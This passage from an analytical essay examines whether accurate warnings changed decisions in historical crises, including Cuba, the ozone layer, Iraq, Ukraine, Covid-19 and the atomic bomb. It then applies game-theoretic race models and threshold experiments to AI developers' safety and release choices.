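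Some smaller changes need no reorganisation. The research group fp21 favours placing intelligence analysts inside policy offices, where they can see which questions matter. Officials interviewed for the *Roadmap* opposed forcing analysts to use a forecast, but nearly all thought that an analyst who disagreed with one should explain why. A laboratory could likewise require its executives to keep a written record of why they overruled a forecast, which would give them a reason to read it first.

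An AI adviser can help with some of these obstacles by answering a minister's exact question in minutes and explaining its reasoning, which should make forecasts more relevant. But few of the interviewees blamed awkward software or opaque methods for the prediction market's failure. Faster and clearer forecasts would still need an agency willing to run the system and leaders who want to know the odds.

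### From reminder letters to AI releases

The field experiments give a rough idea of how much evidence changes behaviour when the change is easy. Inviting a mayor to the Brazilian session raised the chance of adoption by about four percentage points, and attending raised it by about ten. In the American cities, adoption was five points higher after a clear success than after other results. All three figures have wide margins of error. The illustrative calculation of the causal chain assumed a 25% chance of uptake and a 30% chance that the decision then changes, which gives a combined chance of 7.5%. That is within the range for tax letters, so it may be too high for a decision that could cost a company billions.

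Better information will probably have less effect on decisions about AI. The mayors learned how to collect more money, but a laboratory head who delays a model gives up revenue, perhaps to a competitor. The mayors could also rely on several randomised trials, whereas nobody can randomly release or withhold advanced AI systems and compare how many catastrophes follow. The officers who wanted to wait before a hostage rescue were considering a fictional case in which no rival could get ahead during the delay. Real commanders who expect an enemy to deploy an AI weapon first may think waiting is too dangerous.

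On the other hand, leaders may pay more attention when the stakes are high. City employees said that successful ideas lapsed because leaders didn't make them a priority, but a credible warning of catastrophe would be hard to treat as a minor matter. Companies can act quickly on a warning when they want to. In The Cipher Brief, a former American intelligence officer who had joined a large company describes how it relocated staff before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But that decision protected the company's own people and did not require it to give up its main business.

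The same article describes a problem that persists even when the stakes are high. An official who acts on a false alarm takes the blame alone, while many people share the blame for ignoring a real danger. Suppose an official would lose two units of reputation for acting on a false alarm and ten for ignoring a real danger. The official does better by waiting unless the danger is more than about 17% likely. If acting does society five units of harm and prevents a disaster that would do 1,000, society does better when the official acts on any risk above 0.5%. A self-interested official won't act on an accurate forecast between those two figures, and many estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe fall in that range.

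Inertia could help or hinder safety. A company that already reviews every model before release can add a test to that review, much as a city can reword a letter it already sends. Setting up an outside body with power to stop a release is more like sending a new letter, and even strong evidence may not be enough to make it happen. The company could also write a threshold into its existing review, such as delaying any release when the estimated risk of losing control exceeds 1%. An executive who followed that rule would be less exposed to blame for a false alarm. But executives could change the rule when a competitor was about to launch, so it would need protection from them.

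## Historical warnings and the decisions that followed

Past decisions about wars and epidemics had stakes closer to those of an AI catastrophe than Brazilian mayors' decisions about whether to send tax reminders. But nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without the warning, so every claim about what a warning achieved is partly a guess. To keep the guesses comparable, it helps to ask the same questions about each case: what people knew and when, who received the information, which decision changed, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

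### Why famous warnings are a biased sample

Historians and official inquiries study disasters that happened far more often than disasters that didn't. Suppose officials receive 100 accurate warnings, heed 60 and ignore 40. Historians then write about 30 of the ignored warnings and only six of the heeded ones. In their histories, officials ignored 30 of 36 warnings, or 83%, when the true figure is 40%.

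A warning that prevents a disaster can look like a false alarm, while people who dismiss every warning can have an excellent record of accuracy. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, quotes a retired British official who supposedly heard predictions of war every year from 1903 to 1950: "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." He would have been right about 96% of the time but would have missed both world wars.

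Intelligence agencies are also right more often than their famous failures suggest. War on the Rocks reports that a review led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, found that American intelligence had been right about events roughly three times in four. That average covers many ordinary events, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on rare and extreme ones.

The cases of Cuba, the ozone layer, Iraq, Ukraine and the Covid-19 pandemic had very different outcomes. They can show how a warning succeeds or fails, but not how often each happens.

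### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed a Soviet missile site under construction in Cuba. CIA specialists identified the missiles, and President Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. Some of his advisers wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy discussed the options in secret until 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade instead.

The photographs helped by giving Kennedy time as well as proof. He learned of the missiles while the sites were still unfinished and before the Soviet government realized he knew, so he could take six days to decide. This is an inference from the order of events, but Robert Kennedy's later view that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier supports it.

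Kennedy and his advisers were still missing vital facts. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. Low-level flights from 23 October took more detailed pictures, but analysts missed a bunker near Managua, Cuba, that held warheads for short-range weapons (*The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, Smithsonian Magazine). *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) also lists Soviet troops and nuclear torpedoes among the intelligence misses.

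The short-range weapons mattered most to the choice between a blockade and an invasion. On 25 October, analysts spotted launchers for Luna missiles, which could carry nuclear warheads. But the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that American policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had already arrived. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion, American troops might have landed within range of nuclear weapons that nobody in Washington knew were ready for use.

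Good information therefore helped Kennedy avoid a disaster whose full scale he did not know. It is less clear whether discovering the missiles lowered the overall risk of nuclear war. Without the photographs, he would not have been considering an attack on Cuba that week. He might have discovered the missiles later, when they were ready to fire and he had less time to think, or he might have accepted them.

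### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Thirteen years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013).

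American shoppers and consumer-goods companies responded before most governments did. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed ending most uses of CFCs in aerosols. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists investigated. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

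The warning then lost much of its influence. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from earlier estimates of 10–15% or more to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on CFC substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were still on sale. Dialogue Earth reports that the company had identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, as early as 1976.

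In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) recounts that they had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellite data had not revealed the drop because computers automatically rejected readings so far below model predictions.

Scientists could not yet prove what had caused the hole, but it alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline had not. In 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice to limit production, and in September DuPont publicly supported international controls.

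DuPont also had commercial reasons. The price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. Customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs, but they could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

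European producers were slower to change their minds. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls finding an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. The evidence was also still open to dispute. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years at existing emissions.

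The countries that signed the treaty in September 1987 agreed to halve production by the end of the century. They also set up panels of experts to review the evidence, so that later meetings could change the targets. About two weeks after the signing, scientists announced high levels of chlorine over Antarctica, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen over the northern hemisphere. DuPont decided within a week to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out production completely by 2000 and to create a fund to help poorer countries.

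Benedick calls science the indispensable element in this success. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's interests, though they think the science, politics and economic incentives were all necessary. The timing supports their view, since DuPont knew of a substitute for a decade without selling it, so having one was not enough. The 1974 theory alone led to the removal of CFCs from American spray cans but not from refrigerators. Once the ozone hole made strict regulation likely, the substitutes became a business opportunity for DuPont.

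Without the theory, governments would probably have acted much later. Scientists might still have discovered the ozone hole, but they would have had to start looking for its cause while production kept growing. Chlorine levels over Antarctica had tripled before any effect on ozone was visible, so if governments had waited for visible harm, much of the damage would have been unavoidable.

### Iraq, 2002

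In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The official WMD Commission's *Case Study* later concluded that these judgements "were all wrong".

The evidence on Iraq's weapons programmes was thin, and analysts failed to test it. Nearly everything they had on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Most agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although the tubes were identical in size and material to those in Iraq's ordinary rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called that a cover story. By then, even contrary evidence seemed to them to confirm their theory.

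The way the agencies combined their views concealed another weakness. The CIA inferred from the tubes that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would not have reached that conclusion without them. The Department of Energy, which had more expertise, thought the tubes were not for enrichment but reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other activities. Each agency therefore rejected the other's main reason. A reader who saw only that "most agencies" agreed would have been too confident in the conclusion.

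Policymakers' demands made careful work harder. A senator requested the estimate on 9 September and wanted it within three weeks, although such documents usually take months. The agencies held one long meeting to agree on the text, and their joint committee of nuclear experts never met to settle the dispute over the tubes. The commission, however, thought the rush did not substantially change the conclusions.

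The White House had asked in May for a public paper on the same subject. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados points to a July draft of that paper, which predates by two months the senator's request for the estimate it supposedly summarised. When officials tried to reconcile the two documents, they removed phrases such as "we assess" from the public version. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that a Senate committee concluded that removing these caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements.

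Political pressure may also have changed the conclusions, but this is still disputed. The commission found no evidence that it did, and the analysts insisted they had believed what they wrote. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) argues that the pressure was indirect. Officials kept asking the same questions until analysts understood which answers were welcome, and the assessments became more certain from the summer of 2002 without much new information. For example, the agencies raised their upper estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons from 100 tons to 500 because Iraq had held roughly that much before the 1991 Gulf War.

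The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. The commission itself found that managers rewarded analysts who agreed with the consensus, and that some analysts felt challenges to it would be unwelcome. The commission relied heavily on what analysts said about their own motives, and people may not notice this kind of influence on themselves.

Few of the people who used the estimate examined it closely. In FactCheck.org's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Jackson cites a Washington Post report that no more than six senators read beyond the five-page summary, although 22 later said they had read all 92 pages. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, read it, found it full of dissent and voted against the war. But Graham was unusual in doubting the conclusions, and even the most sceptical agency thought Iraq was making some effort to acquire nuclear capabilities. According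 to the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the political scientist Robert Jervis also doubts that harder questions would have changed the agencies' analysis much.

The agencies had a better chance to correct the mistake in the following months. Doubts about Curveball spread inside the agencies, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. Inspectors returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived weapons programme. FPRI argues that the agencies barely reconsidered, partly because they had already published their conclusions and would have had to admit an error publicly.

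A correct estimate might not have prevented the Iraq War. Paul Pillar coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments of Iraq, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) quotes his claim that the administration had already decided to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. The administration first asked him for an assessment of Iraq a year after the war began. An accurate estimate could still have lost the administration votes in Congress and support abroad, since the alleged weapons were its main public argument for the war.

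The agencies also produced good work that had little influence. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had accurately predicted how Iraq's ethnic and tribal groups would react after Saddam fell. Policymakers apparently paid little attention to this political analysis, but they accepted the technical analysis of weapons, which was wrong. Kerr and colleagues suggest that secret sources and technical detail made the weapons analysis look like something only the agencies could judge.

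### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

By October 2021, American intelligence had detailed evidence that Russia was planning a major attack on Ukraine. The United States shared its findings with allies and released many of them to the public. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, lists three purposes of these disclosures besides deterrence: countering Russian disinformation, uniting the allies, and reassuring NATO's eastern members that the United States would defend them.

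The main warning, that Russia would invade, was right, but some details were wrong. Officials suggested that the attack might come on 20 January or 16 February, but it came on 24 February. Intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that President Putin did not make a final decision until just before the invasion. For most of that winter, then, nobody could have known the date, but analysts could see whether Russia was preparing. One of the most telling signs was that the army was moving blood supplies towards the border.

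Not everyone believed the warning. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, report that French military intelligence followed the build-up closely but thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The French correctly judged the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh it as they did. They changed their minds the evening before the attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began, and special forces reportedly had to get him out. President Zelensky had also publicly played down the American warnings for months, according to NBC Washington's *US Intel Predicted, Openly Shared Many of Russia's Invasion Plans*.

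The Diplomat (2022) credits the disclosures with weakening Russia's attempts to invent a pretext for the war, pressuring allies to send weapons, and making it easier to impose sanctions quickly. Gustafson and colleagues add that the early warning gave Western countries time to equip and train Ukrainian forces.

But the warning did not stop the invasion, and The Cipher Brief points out that the toughest sanctions and most of the weapons came only after it began. Jones also concludes that publishing intelligence has limited power to deter an attack. Each disclosure can also help the adversary work out whom the United States is spying on.

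If the United States had kept its intelligence secret, Russia would probably still have invaded, and its opponents would have taken longer to agree on a response. It is hard to say how much longer, because seeing the invasion and Ukraine's resistance also united them. The resistance surprised American agencies. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) describes a briefing weeks before the war at which someone asked whether Zelensky would be like Churchill or like Ashraf Ghani, the president who fled Afghanistan in 2021. Western governments that expected a quick Russian victory had less reason to send weapons in advance, so underestimating Ukraine's resistance may help explain why most of the aid arrived late.

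### The pandemic, early 2020

Governments received much the same information about Covid-19 in its first weeks. On 31 December 2019 the authorities in Wuhan disclosed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, and on 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. By then scientists had published the virus's genome, and the disease was known to spread between people.

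Taiwan started checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on the day the outbreak was first announced, and set up a central command for the epidemic on 20 January. In late January South Korean officials asked companies to develop tests, and approved the first one about a week later. Britain's government also followed the outbreak from January, but did not order a lockdown until 23 March. By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 and South Korea about 900. Britain had recorded more than 70,000, or over 1,000 per million people, compared with about 18 per million in South Korea.

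The date of a lockdown alone is a poor measure of how quickly a country responded. New Zealand locked down two days after Britain, but it had about 200 known cases at the time, compared with more than 6,000 in Britain. It had 25 deaths by the end of the year.

Experience probably explains much of the difference. Taiwan had suffered from SARS in 2003 and South Korea from MERS in 2015. Officials in both places readily took a new respiratory disease seriously, and they already had laws and emergency procedures for one. British plans had focused on influenza, which governments do not usually expect to contain.

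Geography and luck also played a part. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands that could close their borders, while thousands of travellers brought the virus to Britain from the rest of Europe before anyone noticed. Comparing what Britain did with what it could have done avoids some of these problems. The country's official Covid-19 inquiry cited a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Such models depend on assumptions about how much people would have changed their behaviour without a lockdown, so the figure is approximate.

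The Cipher Brief lists the start of the pandemic among the cases in which institutions failed to act on a correct warning. That description is fair for Britain but not for Taiwan.

### Whether the fault lies with the users

Betts argued in 1978 that major intelligence failures are due mainly to the psychology of leaders, and less to analysts who overlook relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Betts put the idea more simply in a later book, which the CIA's review quotes: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence." The cases give this thesis mixed support:

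| Case, from best outcome to worst | Quality of the information | What decision-makers did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Right about the cause, too low on the damage | Acted slowly, but before there was proof | The ozone layer is recovering |
| Cuba | Right about the missiles, missed the warheads | Used the time to choose a blockade | No war |
| Covid-19 in Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand | Incomplete but good enough | Acted while cases were few | Few deaths in 2020 |
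| Ukraine | Right about the invasion, wrong about the resistance | Published the warning, sent most aid later | An invasion, with a rapid allied response |
| Covid-19 in Britain | Much the same as in Taiwan | Waited until the virus was widespread | More than 70,000 deaths in 2020 |
| Iraq | Wrong about weapons, right about the aftermath | Used the first and neglected the second | A war over weapons that did not exist |

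Decision-makers were clearly at fault in Britain's response to the pandemic and in the neglect of the political analysis of Iraq. The late aid to Ukraine is a weaker example. But analysts also made serious mistakes. They missed the warheads in Cuba, misjudged Iraq's weapons, and in France failed to predict the invasion of Ukraine. The two groups' failures are roughly equal in number, though the count depends on how finely one divides the cases. Histories of ignored warnings also make decision-makers look worse than they are, because after any disaster an investigator can usually find somebody who predicted it.

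Betts's claim that analysis and decisions influence each other holds up better. In 2002 politicians set the analysts' deadline, the coming war shaped the atmosphere they worked in, and politicians then relied on what the analysts wrote. It makes little sense to blame only one side for that failure.

Betts was also sceptical of the usual remedies, and the Iraq case supports his view. One remedy is to tell analysts to assume the worst so that they don't miss a threat. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 did something close to this in 2002 and reported a threat that did not exist. Issuing warnings more readily has a similar drawback. According to Betts's notes, Israel's military leaders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff had been wrong in May, and in October he could no longer persuade his colleagues.

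### When a warning led to action

Decision-makers were more likely to act when the burden of responding was manageable. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and checking passengers from one city took Taiwan very little effort. By March, the measures that would have worked in Britain required closing much of the economy. Because the burden of acting often grows with delay, an easy early step can matter more than a stronger case for a disruptive one.

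Decision-makers also needed a messenger they trusted. DuPont's managers listened to scientists on their own staff, and an international assessment by about 150 researchers gave rival governments a common set of facts. Kennedy could look at the photographs himself. Many European officials, by contrast, had to decide whether to believe agencies whose reputation the Iraq war had damaged. But trust can also be dangerous without checking, as it was when American policymakers trusted the analysis of Iraq's weapons too much.

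Having more time helped only when decision-makers used it. Kennedy had six days to deliberate, and the negotiators in Montreal had years. Delay is more dangerous in the early weeks of an epidemic. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits one week faces four times as many. In the ozone case, governments avoided a long wait for certainty by agreeing on a modest first step and a procedure for strengthening it. This approach works only when the first step comes early enough and mistakes can still be corrected.

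It also mattered whether the recipient of a warning controlled the danger. DuPont could stop making CFCs, but Western leaders could not call off Putin's invasion, however accurate their information was. They could only use the warnings to prepare for it.

A laboratory head who learns that the company's own model is dangerous has the same kind of control that DuPont had. But DuPont had a more profitable product to sell instead, and the laboratory may have nothing to replace the income lost by waiting. If the warning is about a rival's model, the laboratory head can't stop the danger directly and may speed up, as the United States did when it feared a German atomic bomb and, later, a Soviet lead in missiles.

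## When accurate information speeds up a race

### One decision-maker or several

Someone who decides alone can't expect to lose by learning more, because they can always ignore what they learn. Suppose a laboratory head thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth 10 units, releasing a dangerous one is worth −100, and delaying is worth 0. Releasing the model is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so the head delays. A free and perfectly reliable test would let the head release the model only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the test turned out to be useless, the head could still delay and get 0.

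The general rule is:

**E[ maxₐ u(a | s) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ u(a) ]**

Here a is an action, s is what the person learns, and u is the payoff they expect. On average, picking the best action after learning s is worth at least as much as picking one action in advance. The rule assumes that people weigh the evidence correctly, and the officials who overreacted to good news did not.

The guarantee disappears when other people react to the same information. Suppose two companies are equally likely to be ahead in AI, and a joint project would be worth 4 to each. If they race instead, the leader wins a prize of 10, but the risk of an accident reduces each company's payoff by 4. While neither knows who is ahead, racing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 to each, so both prefer the joint project. If an accurate benchmark then reveals the leader, that company expects 6 from a race and chooses to race, while the other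 expects −4. Before knowing the result, both would have voted against running the benchmark. Once the result is known, they could still keep the joint project by giving the leader 7 and the other company 1, but only if each trusted the other to honor that split.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that examples like this compare two different games. In a single larger game that includes both situations, a player who alone becomes better informed can't end up worse off. The companies in the example lose because both learn from the benchmark and each can respond. Information is also harmless when everyone wants the same outcome and can settle on it. Competing AI developers' interests only partly align, since they all want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about who should win.

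### Two teams in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a model of an AI race. It has the following parts:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
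- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's.

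If two teams, Alpha and Beta, know nothing, and e = 1 and μ = 2, both take full precautions. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would add a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the team would gain nothing.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The weakest teams take the fewest precautions because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

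If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Alpha has a capability of 1.4 and Beta 1.2. Beta could reach a score of 1.2 by dropping all precautions, and it has nothing to lose, because it considers Alpha's victory as bad as a disaster. To stay level with that threat, Alpha has to cut its own safety to 0.2. These are the resulting chances of disaster:

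| What the teams know | Close race (1.4 against 1.2) | Uneven race (1.8 against 0.4) | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 30% | 10% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Full information makes the uneven race safe, because Alpha can see that Beta is no threat, but it makes the close race much more dangerous. With these values, the harm outweighs the benefit.

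The ranking of the last two rows can change. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the average risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. The number of teams can also matter more than what they know. With five teams and the original values, the three averages rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to knowing nothing, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Leading companies can now compare their models on public benchmarks, so knowing nothing is no longer a realistic option for them. The useful comparison is now between the second and third rows.

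### When luck decides the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their version has two states, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

**Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

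A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier result when races are highly decisive and enmity is high. Public knowledge of capabilities is then more dangerous than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capability, because close rivals give up safety for a tiny advantage. The result reverses when luck matters more. A small lead is no longer worth much, so close rivals have less reason to cut corners, and public knowledge stops a state that is far behind from gambling. In one of their simulations, the reversal happens at m = 6. In both models, private knowledge is always at least as dangerous as no knowledge.

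The disagreement matters for AI because nobody has measured m. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller, and American spending grew rapidly. AI developers have learned that more computing power reliably produces better models, which suggests a fairly high m, though a new idea could still let a weaker company overtake a stronger one. The two leading models also roughly tie on Epoch's index, and a close, public race is the most dangerous kind if the race is decisive.

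### Learning about a danger that everyone shares

In these models, information about rivals can raise the risk of disaster, but the 2013 formulas show that learning a disaster would be worse than expected lowers it. In the example with Alpha and Beta, a team got 1 for winning and 0 for either a rival's success or a disaster. Suppose both teams learn that a disaster would be worth −1. A rival's success is now halfway between the best and worst outcomes, which is the same as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5. The average risk falls from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they know everyone's.

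Both teams have to believe the warning for this to work. If only Alpha does, it may slow down and let a less careful Beta win. Many real findings also contain both kinds of information. A company that shows its model can break into well-defended computers warns regulators about a danger but also tells competitors what they could build.

Experiments on climate negotiations show that the type of warning matters too. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten, without mentioning climate to them. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost about €15. The students announced targets and made non-binding pledges before buying any chips.

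Eight of ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was 150 chips. All ten did when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss, whether or not they knew its size. On average, the groups that were uncertain only about the threshold proposed buying 166 chips but bought 77.

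This is because one more chip is worth much more to its buyer when the threshold is known. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys their share of 15 chips, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves less than €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. That is worth about €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The buyer therefore loses money, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

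How precisely does a group need to know the threshold? By the calculation in Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips. The results closely matched:

| Possible threshold | Groups out of ten that bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
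| 150 | 8 |
| 145–155 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) |
| 140–160 | 0 |
| 135–165 | 0 |
| 100–200 | 0 |

Better information may also arrive too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play ten rounds. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then learned a narrower range halfway through. Without such a warning, 30% of groups contributed at least $120. The share was 40% with a warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, 70% with a warning that it was between $108 and $132, and 90% when groups knew the threshold from the start. With only ten groups in each condition, chance could explain the gap between 30% and 70%, although the narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the later rounds.

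If these results carry over to AI, research on where the danger begins would help cooperation more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be. An agreement to stop at a certain capability is easier to keep if everyone knows the next step is the dangerous one. But nobody can locate that step nearly as precisely as the groups needed, and the widely differing estimates of AI risk are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

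AI developers also face temptations that the students did not. No student could win a prize by letting the group fail, and the others could make up for one student's shortfall by buying enough extra chips. Even so, both groups that failed when the threshold and the loss were known failed because one member bought far fewer chips than promised.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built a large industrial programme. The Allies kept racing for years after Germany had mostly dropped out.

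Accounts differ on when the Allies learned that Germany was not close to having a bomb. FAS (1994) reports that British atomic scientists knew as early as summer 1943, but did not press the point and were not believed. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the American mission investigating the German programme, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Preston (2017) holds that the Allies remained unsure until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. All three dates fall before the first atomic test on 16 July 1945.

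The project continued anyway. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat describes leaving in December 1944 because his reason for being there had gone. The reason his colleagues gave most often for staying was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled the project's director, General Leslie Groves, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

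Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the story of Rotblat's departure is more complicated than people usually make it. Rotblat published his account about 40 years after he left. But the CERN Courier agrees that few people at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned whether to continue. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since the laboratory's intelligence chief forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was really leaving.

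The same information might have had more effect in 1942, when the government had not yet built the factories and many scientists were still working mainly out of fear of Germany. By late 1944 the weapon was nearly finished and could be used against Japan instead.

Information about a shared danger had limited influence. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team calculated that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Teller and others were still worried when the test went ahead.

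### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* recalls that by 1960 the American press was reporting that the Soviets had hundreds of working launchers and the United States had none. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

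A 1961 document in the State Department's historical records gives the official estimate for mid-1961 as 50–100 Soviet long-range missile launchers. According to Weapons and Warfare, American Corona satellites photographed Soviet sites that summer, and a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, supplied papers describing problems with the missiles. In September the intelligence agencies cut the estimate to 10–25, as recorded in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They expected 75–125 launchers by mid-1963, while Air Force intelligence expected about 250. A later State Department document puts the number in October 1963 at 105–120, so the corrected forecast was fairly accurate.

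The United States had about 40 of these missiles in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union could have prevented the race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the Americans found out for themselves in September 1961, and most of their build-up came afterwards.

The photographs may still have made a difference, for two reasons. First, Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, reports that the head of the American bomber and missile command had pressed for about ten times as many Minuteman missiles as the country eventually built. Accurate estimates may have helped the government refuse, although a general's opening request is a poor guide to how many it would have built without them. Second, the September estimate also predicted that the Soviet force would grow quickly from late 1962. Missiles take years to build, so planners had to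 respond to the force they expected as well as the one in the photographs.

### Incentives and ignorance

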